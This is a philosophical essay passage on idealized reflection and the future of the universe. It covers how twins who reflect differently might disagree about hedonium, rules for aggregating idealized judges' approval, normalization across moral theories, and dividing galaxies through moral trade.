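A subjectivist could say that idealized desires give more plausible answers. Enoch replies that a theory needs some further rationale, since many theories could be adjusted to give the answers we want. A subjectivist could also point out that people try to imagine their options vividly before they decide. But Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He concedes that his objection doesn't defeat subjectivists who openly want to revise the ordinary idea of value.

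Sobel replies that the facts to be discovered are facts about what the options are like. A careful ice cream tester cleanses her palate between samples and varies their order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first flavor. She can do this without already knowing which flavor she ought to like. Sobel adds that if someone wants a thing only because she misunderstands it, then in a sense she wants something she has imagined rather than the thing itself. Subjectivists therefore have a reason of their own to prefer informed desires.

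He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point for a subjectivist. If Nadia would love butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, it suits her even if she doesn't want it today. And people who ask locals where to eat don't find it alienating that the answer might change what they want.

This is a good defense of telling Nadia what bliss is like, and perhaps of letting her try it, but it does less to justify the rest of her idealization. An accurate forecast of hedonium gives her no reason to prefer simple principles, or to let the machine strengthen her desires once she knows how the bliss feels. Sobel says an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast. If nobody can know what it is like to be a mind with no memory and no friends, his argument supports only part of the comparison Nadia needs to make.

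Enoch continued the exchange in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked the very different roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. That seems right in Nadia's case, because correcting a false belief about hedonium is much easier to justify than deciding for her which of her conflicting values should take priority.

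### Choosing the procedure

We need some standard for deciding whether Nadia's idealization should include the machine, how much simplicity should count, and how long she should think. Carlsmith considers whether this standard could be independent of her attitudes. Full information looks like the best candidate, because no further fact could help a person who knows everything. But knowing everything wouldn't settle whether she should decide in a calm mood or a passionate one, or which of her attitudes are biases. A hedonist might call her loyalty to particular friends a bias, and a pluralist might say the same about her love of tidy theories.

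Nadia could instead choose the procedure she prefers now. But she may have no settled preference, and even if she does, she might reasonably change it on learning where the procedure leads. If her favorite procedure would make her stop caring about her friends, she could take that as a reason to distrust it. She can't do this if her present opinion about procedures is beyond criticism. It is also unclear why that opinion should have more authority than her love for her friends, since both are just things she happens to care about.

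Telling Nadia to use the procedure she would prefer after ideal reflection is circular, like choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under that system. Many procedures would also approve of themselves. After using the machine, Nadia might say that it had helped her see clearly and that everyone should reflect this way. If she had stayed out, she might be just as sure that staying out had kept her sane.

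Adding more checks doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and taking only steps that another ten copies would endorse after considering them for a thousand years. He then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

A more modest approach is to improve Nadia in small steps, each of which she approves beforehand. She might start by getting some sleep and correcting her obvious mistakes, then decide what to do next. This is sensible advice for a tired vet, but it doesn't settle the question of the machine. Suppose she agrees to try it for one minute, enjoys it, and agrees to two minutes the next day. She could approve every increase and end up spending her whole life there, although she would have refused that at the start.

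Yudkowsky accepts that reflection has to start somewhere. He wants a starting procedure that can work out what better procedure people would want, but he doesn't think it has to be perfect. He acknowledges that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each consistent by its own standards, but they might also all lead to essentially the same place.

Carlsmith responds by treating his possible idealized selves as advisers whom he may ignore. The thought that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, distressed a friend of Carlsmith's. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it. Carlsmith also suggests that we can live with some disagreement among our possible selves. None of the selves he finds remotely plausible wants to devote its resources to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him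 to do that, even if those selves disagree about much else. Hedonium is a harder case for Nadia because some of her plausible selves want a universe of it and others think it would be a terrible waste.

### Whether both sides can be right

Suppose Nadia has a twin, Leila, who starts with the same values. Only Nadia's idealization includes the bliss machine. After a thousand years of careful thought, Nadia thinks a universe of hedonium is best, and Leila thinks a universe of friends is far better.

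Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, at least one twin is mistaken, however well she has reasoned, and both are mistaken if the best universe is something else. Realism also gives a clear meaning to the question of whether the machine provided insight, since it either made Nadia better at recognizing value or didn't. But neither twin can check this without relying on views about value that the other rejects.

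Under subjectivism, each twin may be right relative to her own values, much as "the station is on the left" can be true for one person and false for someone facing the other way. This is easier to accept when two people start with different values, but the twins started with the same ones. A subjectivist who thinks those values already determined an answer has to say which procedure reveals it. The alternative is that Nadia's original values didn't determine whether hedonium was best, and her choice about the machine helped settle it.

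In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would converge under either theory. If realism is true, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but the correct view may seem so strange that few of them want to act on it. Suppose hedonium is best. Leila might come to believe this and still not want to build it, just as people can believe they ought to give more to charity and not do so. Some philosophers think moral beliefs always motivate people to some extent. If they're right, she might avoid hearing the argument. How serious this problem is depends on how strange the truth is. Most people wouldn't need much persuading to act on a theory that recommended friendship and enjoyment.

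If subjectivism is true, people have more reason to act on their conclusions but less reason to reach the same ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people may differ over how to resolve their own inconsistencies, which arguments they find persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. Someone who doubts that there are objective values will probably also doubt that any single procedure for idealizing people's values is objectively correct for everybody.

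They also warn against taking much comfort from today's moral agreement, since people have done very little moral reflection so far. They compare this to two people who start walking from the same spot in directions that differ by 10 degrees. The walkers will be less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing guides the walkers. If both were heading for the same mountain, they would get closer together as they approached it, even from opposite sides.

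Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible that almost nobody would converge, or that a wide range of humans, aliens and AIs would, than that only humans would. They think shared human preferences are too weak a guide to produce agreement, so something about the world would have to bring people together, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view. Anything like that could also influence other kinds of mind.

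Deferring to ideal reflection may be good advice for a person who has no idea what she values, since she would gain if everyone converges and lose nothing if nobody does. But Leila already cares deeply about her friends. If she defers to a procedure that happens to produce a hedonist, she gives up something she values now for a result that another procedure could have reversed.

Carlsmith calls it a convenient and so far undefended hypothesis that most people would end up with very similar values after reflection. But he doubts that small differences between people would usually be disastrous. He compares people with a paperclip maximizer and guesses that "tons of humans would do way better-than-paperclips" if their values shaped the future.

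This could be true even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right to doubt convergence. On their scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, Leila might give a universe of paperclips 0 and Nadia's hedonium 0.05. She would then much prefer the hedonium to the paperclips, but still think it had only a twentieth of the value of the best feasible future.

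## Which idealizations must approve, and how strongly

Nadia and Leila reach opposite verdicts on hedonium after a thousand years of careful thought. If we want to judge a future by what people would value after ideal reflection, we therefore need a rule for combining their verdicts, which we can call an endorsement threshold. The rule has to say whether approval must come from some, most or all of the idealizations, or from a weighted average of them. It also has to say what approval means. "Everyone would endorse this future on reflection" could mean that everyone would think it nearly as good as any future could be, or only that everyone would prefer it to extinction.

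### Three judges and three futures

Suppose reflection produces only three kinds of judge: a hedonist, a linear pluralist who wants as many rich lives as possible, and a bounded pluralist. The bounded pluralist thinks one star system of rich lives already achieves most of what matters, and that pleasure alone can never achieve more than a twentieth of it.

Each judge scores a universe of hedonium, a civilization of rich lives that fills the same galaxies, and the common-sense utopia of about a hundred billion free and happy people. Each judge gives extinction a score of 0 and her own best feasible future a score of 1. The scores are original to this analysis and purely illustrative.

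| | Hedonist | Linear pluralist | Bounded pluralist | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonium | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Rich cosmic civilization | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Common-sense utopia | About 0 | About 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

The common-sense utopia gets almost nothing from the two linear judges because it needs only about one star system, and there are roughly 10²² stars within reach. Both still think it slightly better than extinction. The futures that pass depend on the rule:

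| Who must approve | Better than extinction | At least 0.5 | At least 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some judge | All three futures | All three futures | Hedonium and the rich civilization |
| Most judges | All three futures | The rich civilization | The rich civilization |
| Every judge | All three futures | None | None |
| The average of the judges | All three futures | The rich civilization | None |

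So a hedonist and a pluralist could both truthfully say that their favorite future passes the test of ideal reflection, if each had a different rule in mind.

### What approval means

The bars of 0.5 and 0.9 come from Forethought, where Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" above 0.5 and "near-best" above 0.9. They add that there is nothing special about the lower bar. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, although only the second improvement crosses the 0.5 bar.

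The bounded pluralist values hedonium at 0.05, so she would choose it for certain over a 4 per cent chance of the best future and extinction otherwise, but not over a 6 per cent chance. She approves of hedonium if approval only means preferring it to extinction, but most people wouldn't call that an endorsement.

That bar is very low. A universe of paperclips with one happy mouse would pass, as long as every judge thought a happy mouse was better than nothing. But extinction may not be the realistic alternative. If the choice is between hedonium and the common-sense utopia, the hedonist prefers hedonium. So does the linear pluralist, because 0.001 of an enormous value is still far more than one star system can provide. A majority would then choose hedonium, even though two of the three judges think it loses at least 95 per cent of the possible value.

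The top of the scale can also move, because the best feasible future is defined as the one at the 99.99th percentile, which depends on how likely each future is. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anybody fills the universe with hedonium. The hedonist's 99.99th-percentile future might then have hedonium in 1 per cent of the galaxies and nothing in the rest. If that future scores 1, a full universe of hedonium scores 100, and the rich civilization rises from 0.001 to 0.1 without any change in the hedonist's values. The table avoids this problem by assuming that each judge's favorite future is likely enough to set the top of the scale.

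Some people can't give scores. To give them, a judge must be able to rank any two gambles, and her rankings must be consistent. For example, if she prefers one future to another, adding the same chance of some third future to both shouldn't reverse her preference. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that the Ten Commandments don't specify whether coveting a neighbor's wife is worse than forgetting the Sabbath, or by how much. Someone who thinks making hedonium breaks a commandment could vote against it, but we would have to invent a score for her to include her in an average.

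### One approval or one veto

If a future needs approval from only one idealization, almost any future can pass. Parfit described a hedonist who cares about his future experiences except for those on future Tuesdays. He would schedule an agonizing operation for next Tuesday to avoid mild discomfort on Monday. Sharon Street has defended the coherence of such attitudes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) relates one complication she raises: if, at midnight on Monday, the man starts caring about his pain, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war.

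A judge who never cares about suffering on Tuesdays, whether his own or anyone else's, might give an approval score of 0.99 to a civilization that is blissful six days a week and in agony every Tuesday. If he has made no mistake by his own standards, that civilization passes any threshold below 0.99.

We could count only idealizations of people alive now. That would probably exclude the man who ignores Tuesdays, but it may not exclude much else. With billions of people and many ways to idealize each of them, one of these idealizations could easily approve of something that nearly everyone else would find horrible. The rule also doesn't help us choose between hedonium and the rich civilization, since both pass.

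Requiring approval from at least one idealization of someone is more useful for ruling futures out than for endorsing them. Competition could produce Bostrom's wealthy society without consciousness even if no idealization of anyone would approve of it. In that case, nobody could defend that society by appealing to what people would value after reflection.

Requiring everyone's approval gives each judge a veto. In the table, no future passes at any bar above 0.001, and at exactly 0.001 hedonium and the rich civilization both pass. The rule is therefore indifferent between them, although all three judges care enormously which one happens. (Dividing the galaxies between the judges could do much better.)

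Adding a single strict negative utilitarian to the judges is enough to stop every future from passing even the lowest bar. She considers hedonium exactly as good as extinction, not better, and any suffering in the other two futures makes them worse than extinction to her.

Leaving the galaxies empty also needs a justification, even if it seems appropriately cautious to let a single careful person veto converting the universe. The hedonist would object to empty galaxies at least as strongly as the negative utilitarian objects to filling them.

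### Counting a majority

A majority rule avoids both extremes, but we have to decide what counts as one idealization. Suppose the hedonist's reflection included a day in a bliss machine. We could also idealize her with an hour or a week in the machine. If all three versions become hedonists and we count each one, hedonists outnumber pluralists three to two. At a bar of 0.5, hedonium now passes and the rich civilization fails, although we have only distinguished three versions of one procedure.

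It seems fairer to give each person one vote. But each person has several idealizations, so we need a rule for turning their verdicts into one vote. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have five idealizations each. Three of Ann's and three of Ben's approve of hedonium, but none of Carla's do. If each person's vote follows the majority of their idealizations, hedonium wins by two votes to one, even though only six of the fifteen idealizations approve. In the same way, a political party can win a majority of districts with a minority of the votes.

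Another question is whether to count people who don't exist. *Ideal disagreement* (2010) argues that if two people would disagree even with ideal reasoning, it makes no difference whether the dissenter is real. The post accepts that it does matter in ordinary disagreements, where we presume that somebody has made a mistake we could find. If my thermometer disagrees with yours, at least one of us has learned something, but imagining a thermometer that disagrees with yours teaches us nothing.

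That is persuasive if the question is whether ideal reasoning leads everybody to the same answer. A coherent Tuesday-ignorer shows that it doesn't, even if he is only hypothetical. But it would be strange to give a hypothetical person a vote on what happens to the galaxies. If the threshold is meant to respect people who are alive now, only they should have votes.

Every idealization is merely possible, though. Leila will never actually think for a thousand years, for example. If we count what she would conclude under one procedure, we can't dismiss what she would conclude under another just because that procedure won't happen. And if there are infinitely many procedures, "most of them" has no definite meaning until we say how much weight each one gets.

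Majorities can also approve a series of changes that leaves everybody worse off. Suppose each of three projects would benefit two judges by 1 unit each and harm the third by 3 units, with a different loser each time. Two judges approve each project, so all three go ahead, and every judge gains 2 units but loses 3. Voting on complete futures would avoid this, but only if the judges could foresee all the projects before voting on any of them.

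### Putting the judges on one scale

Averaging takes account of how much each judge cares, which voting ignores, but it only makes sense if the judges' scores are on the same scale. Suppose we multiply all the hedonist's scores by 1,000. She still ranks every future and every gamble as before, so her values haven't changed. But hedonium now averages about 333 and the rich civilization about 1. Doubling her scores is enough for hedonium to win, by 0.68 to 0.67.

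Makins calls this the scale problem. A person's rankings determine her scores only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. He distinguishes it from the reference problem, which is that "better" may mean such different things in two theories that no common unit exists.

One response is to look for something the judges agree on. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, proposes comparing theories only when they share principles strong enough to support the comparison. The hedonist and the linear pluralist look like good candidates, since both think pleasure is good.

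But the result depends on which pleasure the hedonist and the pluralist are assumed to value equally. If it is the pleasure in hedonium, the pluralist's score of 0.001 for hedonium must equal the hedonist's 1, so we multiply all the pluralist's scores by 1,000. The rich civilization's average score then beats hedonium's by 500 to 1. Suppose instead that they agree about the pleasure in rich lives, and that this pleasure provides a quarter of the civilization's value for the pluralist. The hedonist's score of 0.001 for the civilization must then equal 0.25, so we multiply all her scores by 250, and hedonium wins by 125 to about 0.6.

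The pluralist can't accept both comparisons. She could say that pleasure is worth more when it comes with friendship and knowledge, but the hedonist denies this, so that claim can't be a neutral premise.

A different approach gives every theory equal influence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) call this the principle of equal say in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They discuss it mainly for a person uncertain between moral theories, but the same mathematics applies to people with different preferences. The simplest version makes the distance between the best and worst options the same for every theory or person.

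They show how this can go wrong with the example of Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. She is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarianism whose value ranges from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory on which every act is either permitted or forbidden, and lying is forbidden. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie should then let her family die, even if her confidence in the second theory falls to 0.000001 per cent.

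Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors tentatively prefer to equalize the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores spread around their average. This gives less influence to a theory that puts nearly every option at one of two extremes. They acknowledge the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If some theories do imply that more is at stake, it seems wrong to shrink their scores. The objection is weaker when each set of scores belongs to an idealization of a living person, because that person can be treated unfairly.

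Equalizing the variance of each judge's scores can have a surprising effect on hedonium. The variance depends on how likely each future is, so suppose first that extinction and the three futures in the table are equally likely. If we divide each judge's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), the rich civilization averages 1.5 and hedonium 0.8.

Now suppose that hedonium has a probability of 1 per cent, the rich civilization 19 per cent, and the common-sense utopia and extinction 40 per cent each. Because hedonium is unlikely and the hedonist gives almost the same score to everything else, her scores now have a very small spread, and dividing by that spread makes hedonium's score much larger. Hedonium then averages 3.4 and the rich civilization 1.6, so hedonium wins even though nobody likes it more than before.

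One could reply that equal say requires this. The hedonist has no strong views about the likely futures, so she gets more influence over the unlikely one she cares about. But then we can't apply the threshold without first forecasting the future, and the forecast may depend on which future people choose.

### How the method changes the choice

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several of these methods using three versions of utilitarianism, giving each a third of the weight. In the first, value has no limit in either direction. In the second, it has an upper limit but no lower limit. In the third, it has both.

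| | No limits | Ceiling only | Ceiling and floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −10,000 | −1 |

A simple average gives the common-sense utopia about 0.533. But this treats the distance from extinction to the best feasible future as equal on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is implausible. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the universe people could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the view with no limits, that makes the best feasible future more than a billion times better. If its score stays at 1, the score for saving a city, or for anything else of a fixed size, has to fall to less than a billionth of what it was. It seems absurd that a view should lose nearly all its influence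 over such choices because the universe is larger than people thought. The hedonium scores above have the same problem because they use the same scale.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing the views in pairs. Suffering seems equally bad on the two views without a floor, and the best future seems equally good on the two with a ceiling. Together these comparisons put all three views on one scale. The worst feasible future must then score −10,000 on the view with no limits, as it does on the other view without a floor. To get that score, we multiply the no-limits view's scores by 10,000, which makes its best feasible future worth 10,000.

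They then consider two options. The safer one has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a eutopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The riskier one has a 70 per cent chance of a eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. If we treat these extremes as the best and worst feasible futures, the scores above give these averages:

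| | Safer option | Riskier option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Comparison in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

The riskier option is far worse than extinction by one method and ten times as good as the safer option by the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach the same two conclusions, and find that equalizing the variance makes the safer option slightly more attractive than the riskier one.

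They tentatively suggest that views without a ceiling should usually have more influence when every option is better than extinction. They also mention a possible reply. Before knowing what the universe was like, someone with such a view might have chosen to give it the most influence in universes where far more value was possible, perhaps an infinite amount. The view would then have very little influence in ours.

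Giving linear views more influence wouldn't settle the dispute over hedonium, because the hedonist and the linear pluralist both hold linear views. If we multiply both of their scores by 1,000 and leave the bounded pluralist's unchanged, the rich civilization averages 334.0 and hedonium 333.7, while the common-sense utopia stays far behind at about 0.27. The top two are so close that the bounded pluralist's score decides between them.

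Every rule that avoids comparing theories directly can go wrong over a series of decisions. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that equalizing the variance can recommend choices that together are worse in expectation according to every theory the person takes seriously. Following the theory one finds most likely can do the same. The problem resembles that of the three projects, which each won a majority but together left all the judges worse off.

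Makins would avoid the problem of scale by asking Leila how much she would want hedonium if she supposed that hedonism was true, rather than how much value hedonism assigns to it. All her answers would then be her own desires, on her own scale. He also wants those desires to reflect a compromise between morality and other concerns, such as self-interest.

This is a sensible way for Leila to decide what to do under moral uncertainty. It is less suitable as a test of what she would value after ideal reflection, because the strength of her present desires would determine the answer. If she finds hedonium so unappealing that she would barely want it even supposing hedonism is true, hedonism would have almost no influence, possibly because of a prejudice that reflection was supposed to correct.

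### How far reflection may go

Since counting every idealization equally causes so much trouble, we could give less weight to those that end up far from people's present values. A future can be far from those values in two ways. It is distant in content if it contains little of what people now care about, and distant in reasoning if it would take a lot of argument and explanation to get from people's present values to approving of it. This distinction is original to this report, though Yudkowsky's account of distance in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is mostly about reasoning.

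Yudkowsky calls a wish short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once somebody explained it. A medium-distance wish is one she would accept after long education and argument, and it would then seem obvious to her. A long-distance wish is one she could not currently understand. He also considers how firm each step of the extrapolation is.

| | Short or medium distance in reasoning | Long distance in reasoning |
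| --- | --- | --- |
| Near in content | Common-sense utopia | A world of friends and families, chosen for reasons no human could follow |
| Far in content | Hedonium | The mirror-like machines that galaxy Joe prefers |

Hedonium is about as different from life today as a future with any happiness in it can be, since it may have no friends, families, music or memories. But the reasoning that leads someone to endorse it can be short. Suppose Leila accepts that pain is bad whoever feels it, that pleasure is good in the same way, and that helping twice as many people does twice as much good. She then comes to believe that friendship matters only because of how it feels, that it makes no difference what a happy mind is made of, and that an outcome's value is total pleasure minus total pain. Each claim takes a few minutes to explain, and many thoughtful people have accepted it. Together with a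 forecast about how to produce pleasure efficiently, these claims bring her most of the way to endorsing hedonium.

A limit on content would exclude hedonium, but it would also exclude much moral progress. A society that depended on slavery could have called abolition too distant from its values. Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to go far enough to reveal which of our ordinary practices will later horrify us, as slavery does now. His possible examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

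People also disagree about how to measure distance in content. A hedonist would say hedonium is full of the one thing Leila has always valued, while Leila would say it lacks nearly everything she values. We can't tell who is right without deciding whether her friendships matter apart from the pleasure in them, which is the question reflection was supposed to answer.

Limiting the distance in reasoning has a different weakness, in that it may let hedonium through. We could cap the number of steps, but the number depends on how we divide up the argument. "Accept hedonistic utilitarianism" could be one step or twenty. We could also require each step to seem reasonable, but a chain of reasonable steps can have an unreasonable conclusion. If Leila thinks each of the six claims is 80 per cent likely to be right, and the claims are independent, her confidence that all six are right should be only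 about 26 per cent. It would be better to ask how confident she is in the whole argument, and to let her count her horror at the conclusion as evidence against it.

A hedonist might object that this gives Leila's present reaction to hedonium too much authority. The objection would be fair if she could never revise that reaction. But if she may reconsider both the steps and the conclusion, she is back to balancing intuitions against principles, and the limit on distance adds nothing further.

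A limit on reflection time would be easier to state. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which people start from the same place and move in independent directions. In the simplest version, each person's expected distance from the start grows with the square root of the time they spend reflecting, and the expected distance between two people is always about 1.4 times as large. Reflecting for a hundred years instead of one would therefore take them ten times as far from both their starting point and each other.

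People hope to correct mistakes as they reflect, and a time limit would cut off those corrections along with the random drift. Stopping early would make sense if reflection were random, since nothing would improve with more of it. A time limit might not even exclude hedonium, because Leila could go through the whole argument for it in an afternoon.

Distance could instead affect how much agreement an action needs. Yudkowsky's original rules gave distant selves more power to block a wish than to act on it. They also required more agreement for steering humanity into a narrower range of futures. A universe of hedonium is an extremely narrow range of futures, so building it would need very broad agreement among idealizations fairly close to people's present selves, while preventing it would need much less agreement.

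A rule that makes hedonium easier to block than to build fits the widespread feeling that nobody should convert the galaxies because of a clever argument. But a hedonist wouldn't regard the rule as neutral. To her, every year that the galaxies stay empty while people deliberate is a year of bliss that nobody feels, and the rule can make that loss permanent. She could accept a short delay for a better chance of getting the answer right, but the rule would have to set a deadline.

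## Dividing the universe between rival values

No single-value future can satisfy both a hedonist and a pluralist who wants as many rich lives as possible, but the galaxies could be divided between them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose task is to work out what is morally right and do it. If hedonistic utilitarianism turned out to be correct, the AI would turn everything within reach into hedonium, and everyone would probably die, because human brains are an inefficient way to make pleasure. Bostrom would rather keep "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", where people and animals could flourish for billions of years while about a hundred billion other galaxies became hedonium.

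If hedonistic utilitarianism is correct, keeping the preserve is wrong, because another choice would produce more pleasure. Bostrom accepts that anyone who prefers the preserve doesn't always put morality first. But he thinks such a person can still give morality great weight, since the result is nearly as good "in fractional terms".

Häggström (2014) disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Both plans do the same thing with every other galaxy, so he thinks only the Milky Way matters to the choice between them. Perhaps 10²⁴ beings could thrive there if it were preserved, while 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could live there if it became hedonium. On hedonistic utilitarianism, preserving it would then be far worse than every other immoral act that anyone has committed on Earth. He compares appealing to the small fraction lost with excusing a murder because more than seven billion people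 are still alive.

Häggström admits that he too would be inclined to choose the preserve, and that he might be seduced by the argument about fractions. His later paper *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes the choice as one between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe, and calls Bostrom's answer "an astonishing compromise".

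His objection seems right if we know that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, as Bostrom's example supposes. A loss doesn't get smaller because a much larger good exists elsewhere. Fractions are more relevant when people disagree about what is good, or when one person is unsure, because each view then has a claim to some influence over the result.

### Who would accept the preserve

The hedonist, the linear pluralist and the bounded pluralist, who scored hedonium earlier, each value the bargain differently. Suppose 20 billion galaxies are within reach. (Bostrom's hundred billion is closer to the number that astronomers can observe. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that about 170 billion bright galaxies are observable, but that radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, or roughly ten billion galaxies' worth.) As before, each judge scores extinction 0 and their own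 best future 1. Suppose also that the bounded pluralist scores a single galaxy of rich lives 0.99.

| | Hedonist | Linear pluralist | Bounded pluralist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only hedonium | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Hedonium, with one galaxy of rich lives | Almost 1 | About 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Half hedonium, half rich lives | 0.5005 | 0.5005 | Almost 1 |
| Rich lives, with one galaxy of hedonium | About 0.001 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
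| Only rich lives | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

The preserve reduces the value the hedonist gets by one part in 20 billion, the same proportion as ending 20 billion years of bliss one year early. The bounded pluralist gets nearly everything she wants. If these two were the only judges, the preserve would meet a threshold of 0.9 for both, and neither undivided future would.

The linear pluralist gains almost nothing if one galaxy is set aside for rich lives and the rest becomes hedonium. To her, the hedonium is worth as much as 20 million galaxies of rich lives, so adding one actual galaxy of such lives hardly changes the total. A hedonist would gain just as little if pluralists took everything else and left her one galaxy.

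The linear pluralist scores an even split higher, and all three judges score it above 0.5. But the two linear judges do so only because each sees a little value in the other's half. If there were a third linear judge who wanted choirs everywhere, an equal three-way split would give each linear judge only about a third of what they wanted.

For the hedonist and the linear pluralist, the even split is also worth exactly as much as tossing a coin for the whole universe. For the bounded pluralist, the split is worth almost 1 and the coin toss only 0.525, since the toss might leave her with nothing but hedonium. So dividing the universe works well when one side's values level off, and how much the two sides disagree about what is good matters much less.

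*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* makes a similar proposal about digital minds that get far more well-being from resources than humans can. Giving these minds 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent would be about 99.99 per cent as good as possible for a total utilitarian. Shulman and Bostrom think it might also be over 90 per cent as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view, because the human share would still be far larger than everything people have today. The human share of 20 billion galaxies, for example, would be two million. They suggest agreeing to such a split in advance, before anyone knows which side would otherwise get everything.

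### Trade between moral views

A hedonist might leave the preserve alone out of generosity, but she could also benefit from doing so. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) discusses trades that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither would have made the change alone, and both think the world is better for it.

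Trade can help even people whose goals are directly opposed. Ord imagines two colleagues who are about to give $1,000 each to campaigns for and against gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so the colleagues give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. A hedonist and a pluralist who were each about to spend a galaxy's resources fighting the other would have the same reason to make a deal.

Forethought imagines a future in which most people are content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a small group are total utilitarians. The utilitarians could get all the other galaxies through trade, much as a multimillionaire with a tiny share of the world's wealth could collect most of the world's Julius Caesar coins. They might trade resources close to Earth for distant ones, or goods now for galaxies later, since a utilitarian may not care where or when pleasure occurs.

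Suppose bounded pluralists own 98 per cent of the galaxies, and hedonists and linear pluralists own 1 per cent each. The bounded pluralists would sell nearly all of their galaxies for very little. If the other two groups bought equal amounts, each would go from 1 per cent to almost half. They would then have little to trade with each other, because every galaxy one group gained would be lost to the other. If the hedonists had started out richer, they might have bought nearly everything.

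The two linear groups might still agree on what Forethought calls a hybrid good, which uses the same resources to serve both views. If someone could design minds that were 70 per cent as good as hedonium by the hedonist's standards and 70 per cent as good as rich lives by the pluralist's, both would prefer a universe of these minds to an even split. Forethought thinks such designs are unlikely when each view's ideal is very specific. Similarity between the views doesn't help. Two believers who each want the whole universe to worship a different god have less to offer each other than they have to offer an environmentalist. Ruth and Omar, who agree that only pleasure matters but measure it differently, have the same problem.

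There may also be fewer easily satisfied people to buy from than it now seems. Forethought points out that reflection could make more people's values linear, and that very rich people may turn to the desires that are hardest to satisfy. Someone whose moral ideals need only one galaxy might want a thousand more as collector's items, or want more galaxies than her neighbour has.

### Keeping the bargain

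A hedonist who controlled the other galaxies could still increase total pleasure by converting the preserve into hedonium. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, people should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation wouldn't suffer. The bounded pluralist would therefore need more than a promise. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts "iron-clad". Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement.

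Ord also raises a difficulty that is harder to solve with a contract, which is that Victoria has to believe Paul wouldn't have given up meat without the trade. Similarly, if a bounded pluralist had no use for 19,999,999,999 of her galaxies, a hedonist might suspect that she would have given them away anyway, and refuse to offer anything in return.

People outside a deal may also think it makes the world worse. A hedonist and a bounded pluralist could both be delighted with the preserve while the linear pluralist lost 99.9 per cent of what she wanted. Ord doubts that such losses would outweigh the benefits of moral trade if people of all views took part, because many trades also please outsiders. That is plausible for charity and diet, where people make many small trades, but less reassuring for a single division of the universe, since a group that did badly would have no later trades to make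 up for it.

Threats are a more serious problem. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. A trade improves on what would have happened without it, but Alice tries to gain by making the alternative to a deal worse for Bob.

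Someone who wanted more galaxies could threaten to fill a few with agony. Suppose such threats fail and are carried out, leaving 1 per cent of the galaxies full of pain and the rest full of hedonium. On a scale where extinction is 0 and a universe full of hedonium is 1, a hedonist who thinks a galaxy of pain is as bad as a galaxy of hedonium is good would score this result 0.98. If she thinks the pain is 100 times as bad, the result is slightly worse than extinction. For the bounded pluralist, the pain could also outweigh everything good, even with the Milky Way intact, if she counts goods and bads separately and sets no limit on how much the bads can count.

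Forethought concludes that if people can prevent such threats, trade could produce a mostly great future by the standards of nearly every view except the linear ones. If they can't, it expects most views to do badly. It has not studied threats closely and says very little has been published about them, partly because learning about them can make them more likely. People who refuse to make threats may also lose out to those who make them, even if nobody carries one out.

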